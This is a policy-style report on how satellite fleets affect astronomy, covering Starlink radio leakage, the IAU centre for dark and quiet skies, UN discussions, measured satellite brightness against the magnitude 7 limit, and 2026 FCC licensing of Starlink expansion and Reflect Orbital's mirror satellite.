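SpaceX engineers first suggested that the leakage came from the propulsion or electronics of satellites that were still climbing. Grigg and colleagues later found it in satellites already in their final orbits, and the component responsible was still unknown. SpaceX has since begun measuring its satellites' emissions before launch, in chambers that block outside radio signals. Indermuehle and Lourenço call its cooperation "exemplary", but add that a chamber cannot reproduce the temperatures in orbit or the fully deployed solar panels, and that some leaks appeared only after launch.

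Measurements of satellites in orbit can also mislead. *A reversed solar illumination dependence of unintended emission from Starlink Direct-to-Cell satellites* (2026) reports that these satellites' unintended radio emission differs between sunlight and shadow, so tests in sunlight alone would not predict what a telescope receives at night.

SpaceX has said it intends to reduce the leakage, but no study has yet shown that the leakage has fallen across the fleet. Indermuehle and Lourenço combined observations from before and after SpaceX's efforts in their counts, and plan to analyse the trend later. They have held back their data while they consult operators on how to disclose it. Grigg and colleagues published their data so that others could measure any change.

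SpaceX has less incentive to reduce leakage than to practice avoidance. It cannot switch off a satellite's electronics for a few seconds as the satellite passes, and a telescope that sees the whole sky has no single direction for satellites to avoid. Reducing the leakage probably means changing the hardware, as dimming did, and it would not open new areas to customers.

The law on unintended emission is also less clear. Di Vruno and colleagues concluded that the treaty's interference limits do not apply to it, because those limits cover only radiation connected with a transmission. Ordinary electronics on the ground must meet a binding standard for electronic noise, but no such standard applies in space. Indermuehle and Lourenço argue that the treaty already covers unintended emission, because it requires governments to prevent harmful interference from "electrical apparatus or installations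 of any kind". They accept that others read the text differently. Even if they are right, regulators would need a definition of this radiation, a way to measure how much of it orbiting satellites emit, a numerical limit and a means of enforcing that limit.

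## Setting up a standing body for astronomers and operators

Each coordination agreement covers one company and one US agency. But satellites from several fleets leak radio noise, and some of the worst-affected telescopes are in the Netherlands and Australia, outside the NSF's remit. Participants in SATCON2 had already concluded in 2021 that astronomers needed a permanent centre of expertise under the IAU.

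The IAU invited bids to host a standing body for astronomers and operators. An IAU working group recorded that NOIRLab and the SKA Observatory (SKAO) submitted a joint proposal in September 2021, and NOIRLab (2022) announced in February that their bid had won. NOIRLab represents optical astronomy, while SKAO, an intergovernmental organisation that is building large radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, represents radio astronomy. The new body, the IAU CPS, began work on 1 April 2022. It is a virtual centre that coordinates people at the hosts' two headquarters, according to IAU CPS's *Launch of New IAU Centre Safeguarding Astronomy from Satellite Constellation Interference* (2022).

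### Who runs it and who pays

A six-member steering committee supervises the centre. The directors of NOIRLab and SKAO and the IAU's assistant general secretary are automatically members, and each of the three organisations chooses one more. IAU CPS's *About CPS* shows that all six members for 2022 to 2025 came from astronomical organisations, so satellite operators take part in the centre's work but do not control it. Four groups, called hubs, do the work. The table lists their leaders, as given in IAU CPS's *IAU Centre for the Protection of the Dark and Quiet Sky* (2025).

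| Hub | Work | Leaders in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SatHub | Observes satellites, analyses the data and writes software for observatories | Meredith Rawls, Mike Peel, Siegfried Eggl |
| Industry and Technology | Recruits companies and spreads methods of reducing harm | Chris Hofer, Tim Stevenson, Patricia Cooper |
| Policy | Studies space law and drafts responses to regulators | Aaron Boley, Giuliana Rotola |
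| Community Engagement | Gathers the views of amateur astronomers, Indigenous communities and others who use the night sky | John Barentine, Jessica Heim |

The IAU provided seed money for core costs, and the hosts contribute in kind. Volunteers do everything else, including all of the hubs' work, according to the July 2024 IAU CPS brochure *Protecting dark and quiet skies*. The centre had about 350 individual members at the time, with 107 in the United States, 36 in the United Kingdom, four in China and none in Russia. A month later it announced a $750,000 NSF grant for a project to reduce the effect of satellites on science.

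IAU CPS had more than 400 members by March 2025, but its managers wrote in *CPS Newsletter #1* (2025) that carrying out their recommendations would take more money and more of the members' time.

The first agreement between the IAU and the hosts ran for three years. In September 2025 SKAO (2025) reported that the partners had agreed to fund the centre for another five years, until 2030. The new agreement also opened the centre to other partners. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), an intergovernmental organisation with telescopes at three sites in Chile, signed on 9 December 2025. ESO (2025) promised staff and resources in return for a say in decisions, and one of its staff, Betty Kioko, became an associate director. A partner of this kind must contribute at least half of one full-time post, which is very little for a body that tries to follow nearly 17,000 satellites and the rules of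 dozens of governments.

### Which companies take part

The industry hub is free for companies to join, and its stated aim is their "voluntary adoption of recommended mitigations", according to IAU CPS's *Industry & Technology Hub*. Members get technical briefings and assessments of how visible their satellites are. They also discuss dimming methods with competitors in a technical advisory group, which had 14 industry members in mid-2024 and included representatives of 16 constellation projects and manufacturers by March 2025. The newsletter that gives the 2025 figure does not name the 16, but other documents show what some companies have done.

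| Company | Part in the work |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Its employee Chris Hofer co-leads the industry hub |
| SpaceX | Presented its dimming work to the hub in 2023 and offered its mirror film to other operators |
| OneWeb, owned by Eutelsat | Presented its work in 2023; a Eutelsat employee co-chairs a technical group that advises governments |
| AST SpaceMobile | Works with SatHub |
| Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth | Works with SatHub |

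The 2023 entries come from the agenda of IAU CPS's *Virtual Town Hall* (2023). A company that works with SatHub is not necessarily a member. The centre does not name the operators of Qianfan and Guowang, the two large Chinese fleets, among the companies it works with.

Membership does not require a company to meet the brightness limit. Amazon has co-led the hub since at least March 2023, yet its satellites are on average brighter than the limit. Membership is therefore evidence that a company talks to astronomers, but not of how bright its satellites are.

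The centre also pairs companies with volunteer astronomers, who explain what telescopes need and learn how the companies design and fly their satellites. It had arranged six pairings by the end of the scheme's pilot year. Unlike outside observers, an astronomer who sees a design early can point out a bright surface while the engineers can still change it.

### What it has produced

The centre turned the SATCON1 figure into the brightness limit that operators and legislators now cite. Its next large task was a position paper, *Call to Protect the Dark and Quiet Sky from Harmful Interference*, on which astronomers, industry representatives and policy advisers worked for 18 months. IAU CPS's *CPS Urges Action In First Recommendations Paper* (2024) announced it in March 2024. The paper calls on companies to act voluntarily, but it also calls on states to regulate:

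- Licences should contain the magnitude 7 limit, adjusted for altitude, and cover the climb and descent as well as the final orbit.
- Before granting a licence, governments should require an analysis of the fleet's brightness, based on measured properties of its materials, and of its combined radio emissions.
- A worldwide standard should limit the radio noise that leaks from satellites' electronics.

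The paper recommends applying the brightness limit "initially on the basis of best efforts until technology is mature". Astronomers were thus asking governments to require effort from operators, much as SpaceX's agreement with the NSF does. This was realistic at the time, but the recommendation gives no date or test for when the technology counts as mature, so an operator could keep claiming that it is not.

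SatHub built SatChecker, the tool that predicts satellite passes. It also runs a public database of brightness measurements, the Satellite Constellation Observation Repository (SCORE). Anyone can contribute, from a hobbyist estimating by eye to an observatory with a research telescope. Everyone uses the same format, so outsiders can compare fleets without asking the operators for data.

SatHub's members had already coordinated observations of a bright satellite. After AST SpaceMobile launched BlueWalker 3 in September 2022, professional and amateur astronomers in several countries followed it for 130 days and reported in *Nature* that it reached magnitude 0.4 at its brightest. They also saw a part of the launch hardware separate from the satellite and reach magnitude 5.5. That part was missing from public catalogues for four days, so no observatory could have planned around it.

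### A mixed body or a watchdog

Astronomers could have founded a watchdog without companies and still measured satellites in orbit, but it would have been harder for them to get the design details needed to predict brightness before launch. Richard Green, a former interim director of the centre, summarised a UK Space Agency study in *Focus Group of the Group of Friends*. The study found that much of the data on coatings is proprietary, and suggested that companies give it to trusted third parties who could check it without publishing it.

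Philip Diamond, the head of SKAO, thinks cooperation is working. After a workshop with companies and diplomats in December 2025, SKAO (2025) quoted him as saying that he was optimistic and that companies have "heard astronomers and are taking action". Mila Francisco, a Chilean diplomat at the UN in Vienna, also wants companies involved. In her slides, *Advancing Dark and Quiet Skies in COPUOS*, she argues that states make the decisions but need technical knowledge they lack.

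This access is limited because companies in a mixed body still decide what to share. Amazon, for example, had not published its satellites' design when Mallama, Cole and colleagues studied them in 2026, although one of its employees had been co-leading the industry hub for years.

The space lawyers Laura Jamschon Mac Garry and Rafael Moro Aguilar are more cautious than Diamond. In *Dark and Quiet Skies as a COPUOS Agenda Item* (2025), they accept that voluntary cooperation may be enough for now, but doubt that it will be if more constellations go up. Diamond's own organisation, SKAO, has since listed the weaknesses of relying on operators. Its 2026 slides describe the operators' measures as largely voluntary, with limited incentives and no enforcement. The IAU's president, Willy Benz, worries about speed. He writes in *Preserving the dark and quite sky* that building consensus takes "much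 longer" than developing new activities in space.

A mixed body may also come to depend on the companies it is trying to influence. In its brochure, the centre invites donations from companies, institutions and foundations. None of its hosts or partners is an operator, but a body that is short of money and relies on companies for information has reason to avoid offending them.

So far there is little sign that the body has held back from criticising operators. It publicly criticised BlueWalker 3 in November 2022, and it lists the discovery of radio leakage from Starlink among its achievements. Rawls, who had criticised SpaceX's measures to the FCC, helps lead SatHub.

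The risk that a standing body will make expansion look respectable is harder to dismiss. Siegel's doubts about trusting SpaceX apply as much to such a body as to a series of phone calls. The FCC's approval of more Starlink satellites in January 2026 shows how cooperation can help a company get permission to grow, although the FCC cited SpaceX's own promises, not the IAU CPS.

Astronomers could use both approaches, because other organisations can oppose a licence while the centre keeps talking to companies. In 2026 the American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to refuse Reflect Orbital permission for its mirror satellite. The FCC received about 1,800 comments and approved the satellite anyway (Zhang, 2026, *FCC Approves Reflecting Satellite Opposed by Astronomers*), so outside opposition failed in that case too. A watchdog would have been freer to criticise, but it would have had no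 more power than the IAU CPS to stop a launch. On balance the mixed body was the better choice, mainly because astronomers kept control of the steering committee and the measurements.

### From the centre to the United Nations

Only governments can turn the centre's recommendations into law. More than 100 of them are members of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

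In early 2023 seven countries, led by Chile and Spain, proposed a group of experts on satellites and astronomy, with support from the IAU, ESO and SKAO. According to SpaceWatch.Global (2023), the group would have monitored satellites' harm to astronomy, consulted people outside government and recommended remedies. Most states were sympathetic, but some objected to including people from outside government. Francisco adds that the subject touched on security, sovereignty and the strategic uses of large constellations.

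Chile and Spain got around this obstacle by founding an informal Group of Friends of the Dark and Quiet Sky in October 2023, with the IAU CPS as its technical secretariat. Any interested member state or observer organisation can join, and by late 2025 it had 22 states and ten observers. Green and Enrique Allona of Eutelsat co-chair its technical group. This gave companies the kind of role that states had refused to give them in an official group.

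In February 2024, a year after rejecting a similar proposal, the committee's scientific and technical subcommittee agreed to discuss the subject every year from 2025 to 2029, SpaceNews reported. Jamschon Mac Garry and Moro Aguilar count 21 states that spoke under the agenda item in 2025. Most statements have been supportive but general. At the first session, Francisco called for "a balanced approach that embraces technological progress", as quoted in IAU's *UN Meeting Features Satellite Impact on Astronomy*. Australia (2026) welcomed the item as a platform for "ongoing dialogue and action". Chile was more specific and asked for accurate orbital data with timely updates, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*.

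The subcommittee's joint conclusions were weaker still. In its report on the 2025 session, COPUOS "noted" that satellites benefit society and that astronomers had raised concerns, and said a balanced approach was important, but it didn't ask any state to act. The Group of Friends' recommendations went further, but fewer countries backed them. Nine states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, sponsored COPUOS's *Conference Room Paper on Dark and Quiet Skies for Science and Society* (2025), but not the United States or China, home to the largest planned fleets.

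A binding result is unlikely soon, partly because of the consensus rule. The subcommittee also lists the subject only as a single item for discussion, with no working group to draft a text on it. The committee's legal subcommittee, where work on binding rules would probably begin, has not agreed to put the subject on its agenda. Even groups with a mandate to write recommendations move slowly. The working group on the long-term sustainability of space, which now also considers dark skies, could not agree on its work plan in 2026 and will try again in February 2027, according to the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation.

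Voluntary guidelines are a more realistic goal, and the Group of Friends is working on some that states could use in their licences. The Outer Space Institute (2026), a Canadian research network, proposed that states adopt a series of increasingly strict brightness targets. It argues that even non-binding targets can change behaviour over time, and that anyone could check progress by observing the satellites. A series of targets would improve on a single limit that nearly every operator misses, because it would show which companies are getting closer.

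For radio, the ITU's existing treaty offers a more direct route to binding rules. The ITU's members have agreed to study, before their next World Radiocommunication Conference in 2027, how to protect radio telescopes and quiet zones from constellations. But Green reports that the ITU is reluctant to regulate unintended emission.

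## Checking whether the operators kept their word

The FCC has not required SpaceX to report how bright its satellites are, so outsiders had to measure this themselves. SpaceX promised the NSF only that it would keep working towards magnitude 7. Outsiders could measure whether a satellite was fainter than that, but not whether SpaceX had kept working towards it. SpaceX's 2020 promise to make its satellites generally invisible to the naked eye within a week of launch came closer to promising a specific result.

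### Average brightness by fleet

Mallama and Cole found in *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU* that every fleet except OneWeb was too bright on average. Their averages combine readings from electronic detectors with estimates by eye, which is sound because the detectors and the eye respond to nearly the same colours of light.

How often a satellite breaks the limit depends on how widely its brightness varies, as well as on the mean. Mallama and Cole also give the standard deviation, which measures this variation. Starlink's V2 Minis at 485 km had a mean of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 0.75, so a reading one standard deviation fainter than the mean was 6.99, still slightly too bright. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 84% of them broke the limit. The last column of the table gives the same rough estimate for the other fleets.

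| Fleet | Readings | Standard deviation | Estimated share too bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink V1.0 | 60,000 | 0.52 | over 99% |
| Starlink VisorSat | 40,000 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Starlink V1.5 | 268 | 0.73 | 97% |
| Starlink V2 Mini, 550 km | 3,869 | 0.63 | 84% |
| Starlink V2 Mini, 485 km | 570 | 0.75 | 84% |
| Starlink V2 Mini, 450 km | 534 | 0.74 | 92% |
| Starlink Direct-to-Cell | 549 | 1.30 | 92% |
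| Qianfan | 1,161 | 0.94 | 97% |
| Guowang | 455 | 1.16 | 99% |
| OneWeb | 80,000 | 0.71 | 50% |

The same calculation gives a rough test of the 2020 promise that the satellites would be "generally invisible." At 485 km, the Minis were brighter than magnitude 6, the naked-eye threshold, in about 37% of readings. At 450 km the share was 52%, and for the Direct-to-Cell satellites it was 74%. One could argue that the higher Minis meet the promise, but the Direct-to-Cell satellites do not.

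These readings are not a random sample of passes, because observers record the satellites they can see, and those who followed the Minis favoured the brightest angles. Taking more readings in the same way would not correct this. The random error in the mean for the Minis at 485 km is only 0.03 magnitudes, but a preference for bright passes could shift the mean by much more. Anyone who suspects bias because of the authors' work with the IAU CPS can look up many of the electronic readings in the robotic observatory's online database.

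### Six cameras in Ontario

Rayworth and colleagues pointed six video cameras at fixed patches of sky at Elginfield Observatory in Ontario and recorded whatever crossed them, so they did not choose which satellites to observe. The cameras ran on 36 nights, from 7 October to 11 November 2024, and recorded 24,812 tracks from 5,118 satellites in 230 hours of clear sky.

The cameras are off-the-shelf low-light models, and the team adapted its hardware and software from a meteor-monitoring network. Software searches the video, at 25 frames per second, for points of light that move in a nearly straight line. It compares each point with background stars to measure its magnitude, then looks for a match in the public catalogue of orbits. The team also inspected the calibration of every track. Individual magnitudes are uncertain by about 0.15, which is within the 0.25 that the IAU CPS allows.

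The results agree closely with the earlier ones. For satellite types bright enough that the cameras caught nearly all of them, the typical magnitudes in the two studies differ by no more than 0.05. The original Starlinks, for example, had a typical magnitude of 5.0 in the Ontario study and 5.05 in Mallama and Cole's. The two teams used different instruments and different ways of picking satellites, so this agreement is good evidence that both measure brightness correctly.

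The survey covers one site and little more than a month. The team calculated each satellite's limit from its altitude in June 2025, so the limit is wrong for any satellite that changed altitude between the survey and then. The cameras also missed most satellites in the first weeks after launch, when they are brightest, because their orbits are usually not yet public. The survey is also out of date, because since late 2024 SpaceX has lowered thousands of satellites and begun launching its larger V3 model.

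### Why Starlink's rate is 25% or 95%

Rayworth and colleagues recorded 7,422 Starlink passes and found 7,074 of them (95%) too bright. They also used public orbits to calculate how many sunlit Starlinks should have crossed the cameras' views while the cameras were working under a clear sky. The bright passes are only about 25% of that number, which implies a total of about 28,000, of which the cameras recorded roughly one in four.

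The cameras can detect satellites as faint as magnitude 9, but they reliably catch only those at magnitude 6.15 or brighter, so a satellite that met the limit was likely to go unrecorded. The 95% leaves out all the unrecorded passes, which makes Starlink look worse than it is. The 25% makes Starlink look better than it is, because it counts some satellites between magnitude 6.15 and 7 as compliant when they broke the limit but were too faint for the cameras to catch. Some bright passes are probably missing too, because the software failed to match 10% to 20% of its detections to a known satellite, even on clear, moonless nights.

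The true share of Starlink passes that break the limit is therefore higher than 25%. The team estimates that, for all satellites, the real number of passes brighter than magnitude 7 was about 1.6 times the number the cameras recorded. If the same correction holds for Starlink, its rate was about 40%. But the correction relies on radar measurements of satellites' sizes, which predict brightness only roughly. Mallama and Cole's averages suggest a rate above 80% for most Starlink models, though their readings are biased towards bright passes. The true rate probably lies between 40% and 80%, a wide range even though Starlink is the most closely watched fleet in orbit.

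A regulator can use the share of possible passes to predict what an expansion would add, because that share does not depend on the number of satellites. If SpaceX doubles its fleet without changing the design or the orbits, the number of bright passes will also double. Someone with a similar camera can use the share of recorded passes to estimate how many of the Starlinks the camera records will be too bright. But that share is a poor measure of compliance, because the cameras miss most of the satellites that comply.

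A company could quote the 25% and say that its satellites comply three times out of four, while a critic could quote the 95% from the same 7,074 passes. Slingshot's two figures for low orbits, 82% and 28%, are just as easy to quote selectively. A compliance rate means little unless readers know which passes or satellites it covers.

Observers could narrow the range by choosing satellite passes at random in advance and pointing a more sensitive telescope at each one, so that they measure the faint satellites too. Earlier campaigns followed satellites picked in advance, but only in modest numbers.

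The total harm also depends on how many satellites there are, so a percentage of passes can't measure it. Rayworth and colleagues therefore also counted satellites per square degree of sky per minute, a measure similar to one Lawrence has suggested for limits on whole fleets. From this they calculate that a person under a very dark sky could have seen about 44 satellites at any moment in twilight. They also predict that about one in three of Rubin's 30-second twilight exposures will contain a trail.

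### How the operators compare

| Operator | Recorded passes | Too bright, share of recorded | Too bright, share of possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 7,422 | 95% | about 25% |
| OneWeb | 300 | 85% | about 6% |
| Guowang | 18 | 100% | more than 50% |

Guowang has the worst result, but it is based on only 18 passes. Mallama and Cole's 455 readings support it, with the average Guowang satellite at about 11 times the permitted brightness, although the satellites were still climbing at the time. If China launches all 13,000 planned satellites without dimming them, Rayworth and colleagues expect them to become the main source of light pollution from orbit. Discarded rocket stages, which the operators' promises about satellite brightness do not cover, were too bright on about 21% of possible passes.

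OneWeb's 6% looks like near-perfect compliance mostly because the cameras miss many satellites bright enough to break the limit. At OneWeb's altitude of 1,200 km the limit is magnitude 7.85, so a satellite can be 1.7 magnitudes fainter than the cameras reliably catch and still break it. The cameras recorded only 300 of roughly 4,000 possible passes. In Mallama and Cole's larger set of readings, about half of OneWeb's magnitudes are brighter than the limit. That share may have fallen since, because the readings date from 2022 or earlier and OneWeb's satellites have been fading. OneWeb is still the closest of the large fleets to compliance, but the survey does not show that it complies on 94% of passes.

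### What OneWeb proves about feasibility

Rayworth and colleagues conclude from OneWeb's result that effective dimming is "achievable with current technology". They compare OneWeb with Globalstar and Gonets, which are brighter even though they orbit at similar or greater heights. Globalstar's median magnitude was 6.7, and OneWeb's was a fainter 7.3. The cameras missed so many of OneWeb's satellites that its true median is fainter still. Height alone therefore cannot explain why OneWeb is so faint.

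But OneWeb comes so close to the limit largely because its satellites fly so high. A satellite that moves from 550 to 1,200 km looks about 1.7 magnitudes fainter overhead, while the limit becomes only 0.85 magnitudes stricter, so OneWeb gains 0.85 magnitudes from its orbit. If its satellites flew at 550 km and reflected the same amount of light, they would average about magnitude 6.2 and miss the limit by 0.8. Starlink's Minis are much larger, but they averaged a slightly fainter 6.36 at that height.

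OneWeb's record is therefore weaker evidence about Starlink than the survey suggests. It shows that an operator can run a fleet of small satellites at 1,200 km and meet the limit about half the time. To do the same, SpaceX would have to change the size of its satellites or move them to an orbit where they would be in sunlight for most of the night.

OneWeb is a fairer benchmark for the two Chinese fleets, which are heading for orbits of about 1,070 and 1,170 km. At equal distance, Qianfan's satellites are about 5 times as bright as OneWeb's, and Guowang's about 14 times. Altitude does not explain the difference, though the Chinese operators may need larger satellites.

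### The dispute over magnitude 7

In early 2026 SpaceX's record on brightness became part of a licensing dispute. On 4 February the FCC opened its review of SpaceX's plan for up to one million orbital data centres with *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The American Astronomical Society petitioned against the plan. SpaceX answered its opponents on 16 March, and a week later the society replied that SpaceX claimed to have reached magnitude 7 with Starlink but had not done so.

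SpaceX had not written that Starlink met the magnitude 7 limit. Its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) calls magnitude 7 a "goal" and a "target" for the data centres. The company said it would develop dimming techniques for them, "just as with SpaceX's communications satellites". It came closest to claiming success when it proposed guidelines for infrared light "modeled on the successful VM7 framework", where VM7 stands for visual magnitude 7. "Successful" could mean that Starlink meets the limit, or only that SpaceX and astronomers had agreed on a number to aim for.

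Another opponent, the US campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), read the same document in nearly the opposite way. It wrote that SpaceX "admits" it has yet to develop the techniques, but SpaceX had said this only about the new system.

SpaceX gave the FCC no measured magnitudes to support its case, and even its own earlier average for the first generation, 6.48, falls short of the target of 7. The society cited the averages from Mallama and Cole and pointed the FCC to SCORE, the IAU CPS's public database. It also wrote that "most" of SpaceX's current satellites miss the target. Mallama and Cole did not count how many satellites miss it, but their means and standard deviations make this a reasonable conclusion.

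The society was therefore right about the satellites but wrong about what SpaceX had written. A stronger objection would have been that SpaceX could reach its stated goal with every data centre and still break the IAU brightness limit. SpaceX plans to fly the data centres at roughly 686 to 1,002 km, where the limit is between magnitude 7.24 and 7.65. A satellite of magnitude 7 at 1,002 km would be about 80% brighter than the IAU recommends. The society mentioned the stricter limit for higher orbits but made little of the difference.

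The FCC has since approved the plan, according to Michelman (2026), in *Government Approves SpaceX's Plan to Launch One Million Satellites*.

### What outsiders could and could not check

Outsiders could test the brightness of satellites in orbit without SpaceX's permission. They had a numerical limit and a public formula, and anyone under a clear sky can see the satellites. They used public orbital data to identify each satellite they saw and find how high it was flying. A university group could afford the equipment, and Rayworth and colleagues have published the core of their software so that others can repeat the work.

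SpaceX has also encouraged outside measurements. In slides for astronomers, it called shared observations "super helpful" and asked researchers to verify satellite numbers and orbits before publishing. In its July 2026 report, SpaceX urged the FCC and other regulators to evaluate the quality of the orbital data that operators provide, but it has not asked them to do the same for brightness.

Outside checks can also improve what a company says about itself. For example, observers could test SpaceX's explanation for its very bright Direct-to-Cell satellites within months. But such checks come after launch, sometimes long after. The Ontario team published its results almost two years after its last night of observing.

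Other parts of SpaceX's promises remained out of reach:

- **Reflection models.** SpaceX told the FCC that it was refining computer models that "accurately predict" how bright a satellite will look from the ground. The American Astronomical Society replied that SpaceX had published neither the results nor a plan to release them. The laboratory measurements of surfaces that it has shared are not enough when a satellite's shape is unknown.
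- **Future designs.** SpaceX did not state the size of the data centre satellites in its application or in its answer to critics. The society expects them to be larger than the current Starlinks.
- **Infrared light.** The data centres will have to radiate a lot of waste heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. Observers could measure the heat but would have no agreed limit to compare it with, as SpaceX itself notes.
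- **Effort.** Only SpaceX knows which designs it rejected and why.

Astronomers have asked for a way to check designs earlier. In February 2026 the American Astronomical Society (2026) backed a proposal from the National Radio Astronomy Observatory for the FCC's new licensing rules. The proposal would require applicants to assess how bright their satellites will be and let the public comment on the assessment. Astronomers could then compare the predicted brightness with that of the first few satellites in orbit, before the operator launched thousands more.

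## What happened when fleets grew and the regulator stepped back

The brightness limit applies to each satellite separately, so it doesn't set a maximum fleet size. If a fleet grows a hundredfold, each satellite must become 100 times fainter, or 5 magnitudes, to keep the total reflected light the same. In general, if a fleet grows by a factor of N, each satellite must become 2.5 log₁₀(N) magnitudes fainter. The table starts with satellites that just meet the magnitude 7 limit and assumes that the added satellites are similar and in similar orbits.

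| Growth of the fleet | Dimming needed for the same total light | Magnitude each satellite must reach | Number of trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.75 magnitudes | 7.75 | 2 times as many |
| 10 times | 2.5 magnitudes | 9.5 | 10 times as many |
| 100 times | 5 magnitudes | 12 | 100 times as many |

SpaceX's fleet has grown faster than its satellites have dimmed. At 550 km, a V2 Mini is 1.31 magnitudes (3.3 times) fainter than an original Starlink. But SpaceX now has 11,186 Starlinks in orbit, seven times the 1,584 it planned to have by the end of 2020. Even if all of them were as faint as a V2 Mini at 550 km, together they would reflect about twice as much light towards the ground as 1,584 original Starlinks.

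On 30 January 2026 SpaceX applied to launch up to a million more satellites, which would work as data centres in orbit. In its notice of the application, the FCC (2026) quoted the company's description of the fleet as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the power of its star. SpaceX has since named the fleet Starmind.

A million satellites is 89 times the present Starlink fleet. SpaceX's stated goal for these satellites is magnitude 7, which it has equated with the light from a white object of 0.08 square metres. For the million to reflect no more light in total than today's Starlinks would if each were magnitude 7, each would have to be as faint as about magnitude 11.9, equivalent to a white square 3 centimetres on a side. But a data centre satellite needs large solar panels and surfaces to get rid of heat.

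Even that much dimming would not remove the trails from Rubin's images. Hainaut calculates that a satellite of magnitude 7 at 550 km moves so fast that it registers only as brightly as a star of magnitude 18.3 in a 15-second exposure. A satellite of magnitude 11.9 would register at about 23.2, nearly five times as bright as the faintest stars Rubin's camera can detect, which are magnitude 24.9.

### What a million satellites and 50,000 mirrors would do

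Hainaut, who works at ESO, simulated the million data centres as seen from its observatory at Paranal in Chile. The main test case was FORS2, a camera on an 8.2-metre telescope. Its field of view is only 6 arcminutes across, about a fifth of the width of the full Moon, so satellites cross it much less often than they cross Rubin's. Still, 1.3 hours after the end of twilight, a five-minute exposure pointing straight up would contain more than eight trails on average, and one in the most crowded parts of the sky would contain more than 20. A 15-second Rubin exposure would contain a similar number, and the 30-second exposures Rubin has since adopted would contain about twice as many.

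Hainaut counts a strip 5 arcseconds wide as lost for each trail. A FORS2 image is 360 arcseconds across, so one trail spoils about 1.4% of the image, eight spoil about 11%, and twenty would spoil roughly a quarter. With a tenth as many satellites, the loss when pointing straight up would be about 1%. Hainaut recommends keeping the total number below about 100,000, even if all the satellites meet the brightness limit, so that telescopes lose no more to trails than they typically do to technical faults.

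In 2020 astronomers had no such number to propose. They now have one, 100,000 satellites, but it comes from a single study and depends on how much loss astronomers consider tolerable. It also doesn't specify who would get what share. About 17,000 active satellites are already in orbit, and two planned Chinese constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, would each have close to 100,000.

The simulations also show that if satellites meet the limit, their total light matters less than the table above might suggest. About 60,000 such satellites would brighten the night sky by only 0.01% of its natural level. If the effect grows in proportion, a million would add less than 0.2%, and the best observatory sites already tolerate up to 1% from artificial light on the ground. These figures exclude debris, which may add much more light. For a fleet like Starmind, the main harm to large telescopes would therefore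 come from the number of trails, which dimming does not reduce.

Reflect Orbital, a US start-up, wants to use mirrors in orbit to sell sunlight at night, for example to solar power stations. It plans more than 5,000 satellites by 2030 and more than 50,000 by 2035, each lighting up an area about 5 km across. Their size is not yet public, but Hainaut cites a suggestion of 54 by 54 metres. The company has said it will not point its beams at observatories. But no mirror is perfectly smooth, so some light will miss its target, and the air scatters light from a beam in all directions.

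Hainaut estimated this effect with a model made for moonlight, after checking it against observations of the moonlit sky. The sky would become 20% to 30% brighter with 5,000 mirrors and 200% to 300% brighter with 50,000. Even a 10% increase is too much for a leading observatory. The exposure time needed for a faint object rises in proportion to the brightness of the sky, so with 50,000 mirrors an observation that now takes one hour would take three to four. By these figures, a single mirror brightens the sky about as much as 30,000 satellites that just meet the limit. The estimates could change once Reflect Orbital publishes its design, but they would have to be at least 20 times too high for 50,000 mirrors to fall below the 10% level.

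### January 2026: more satellites on the strength of existing promises

The FCC had to decide on both kinds of fleet in 2026, and it began with ordinary Starlinks. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) of 9 January allowed SpaceX another 7,500 second-generation satellites, for a total of 15,000, and deferred a decision on the remaining 14,988. The agency wrote that SpaceX's commitments to astronomers and its work with them "continue to be sufficient to resolve concerns". It cited the company's use of darker materials, its efforts to deflect light away from the Earth and the orbital data it gives astronomers.

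The FCC cited no brightness measurements, although Mallama and Cole had published theirs the year before. It was more exacting about space debris. It found that two second-generation satellites had failed in their first year in a way that prevented controlled disposal, compared with six in the first year of reporting on the older model. It also kept the rule that SpaceX must stop launching if its failed satellites spend too long adrift, which Amazon and Telesat had asked it to drop.

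The FCC recorded in a footnote that SpaceX's satellites are visible to the naked eye just after launch, while climbing and descending, and during manoeuvres to avoid collisions. SpaceX cannot turn them to reduce reflections at those times. The fleet made avoidance manoeuvres often, more than 1,100 times a day in the six months to May 2026. The FCC accepted that SpaceX was working on the problem but set no deadline.

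None of the 16 numbered conditions in the licence concerns optical astronomy. The licence requires a half-yearly report on collisions, failed satellites and re-entries, but not on brightness. SpaceX still has two weaker duties. A general clause at the start of the licence requires it to operate in line with the "commitments set forth by the applicant", which should include those to astronomers. The 2022 condition on coordinating with the NSF still appears to be in force, since SpaceX filed a report under it in July 2026.

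The licence requires SpaceX to move its satellites at 525 to 535 km down to 475 to 485 km, and the other permitted orbits are lower still. This may be the most useful part of the licence for telescopes, although the FCC did not write it for them. The move helps telescopes like Rubin and puts the satellites below the Hubble Space Telescope, which removes most of NASA's worry that they will cross Hubble's images. It is a fixed requirement, unlike the NSF agreement's clause about working towards orbits below 700 km.

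Astronomers did not press their case in this proceeding. The FCC noted that of those who had raised concerns about astronomy in 2022, only Viasat, a competitor of SpaceX, had repeated them. It still considered the 2022 comments, but they could not include anything learned about the satellites since launch.

### July 2026: a mirror outside the agency's authority

Astronomers did fight the next application, Reflect Orbital's request to launch one test satellite, Earendil-1. The American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to refuse it, but on 9 July the FCC approved the satellite for two years at an altitude of about 625 km. The FCC noted that about two-thirds of the comments from individuals appeared to be based on templates.

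The agency gave two reasons for rejecting the objections. It wrote that its licensing power covers a satellite's radio operations and its plan for avoiding debris, but not everything else a satellite does in space. Its rules "do not address the protection of optical astronomy". It added that even if it had the authority, one satellite on a short test was unlikely to do the harm people feared, and that the benefits of testing a new technology outweighed the risk.

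The finding that harm is unlikely depends on there being only one satellite, but the argument about the FCC's authority applies to any number. The FCC insisted that its approval would not predetermine its decision on a larger fleet, and it may well look again at debris and radio interference. But according to Zhang, the American Astronomical Society pointed out that the same reasoning would also prevent the FCC from considering the light reflected by 50,000 mirrors.

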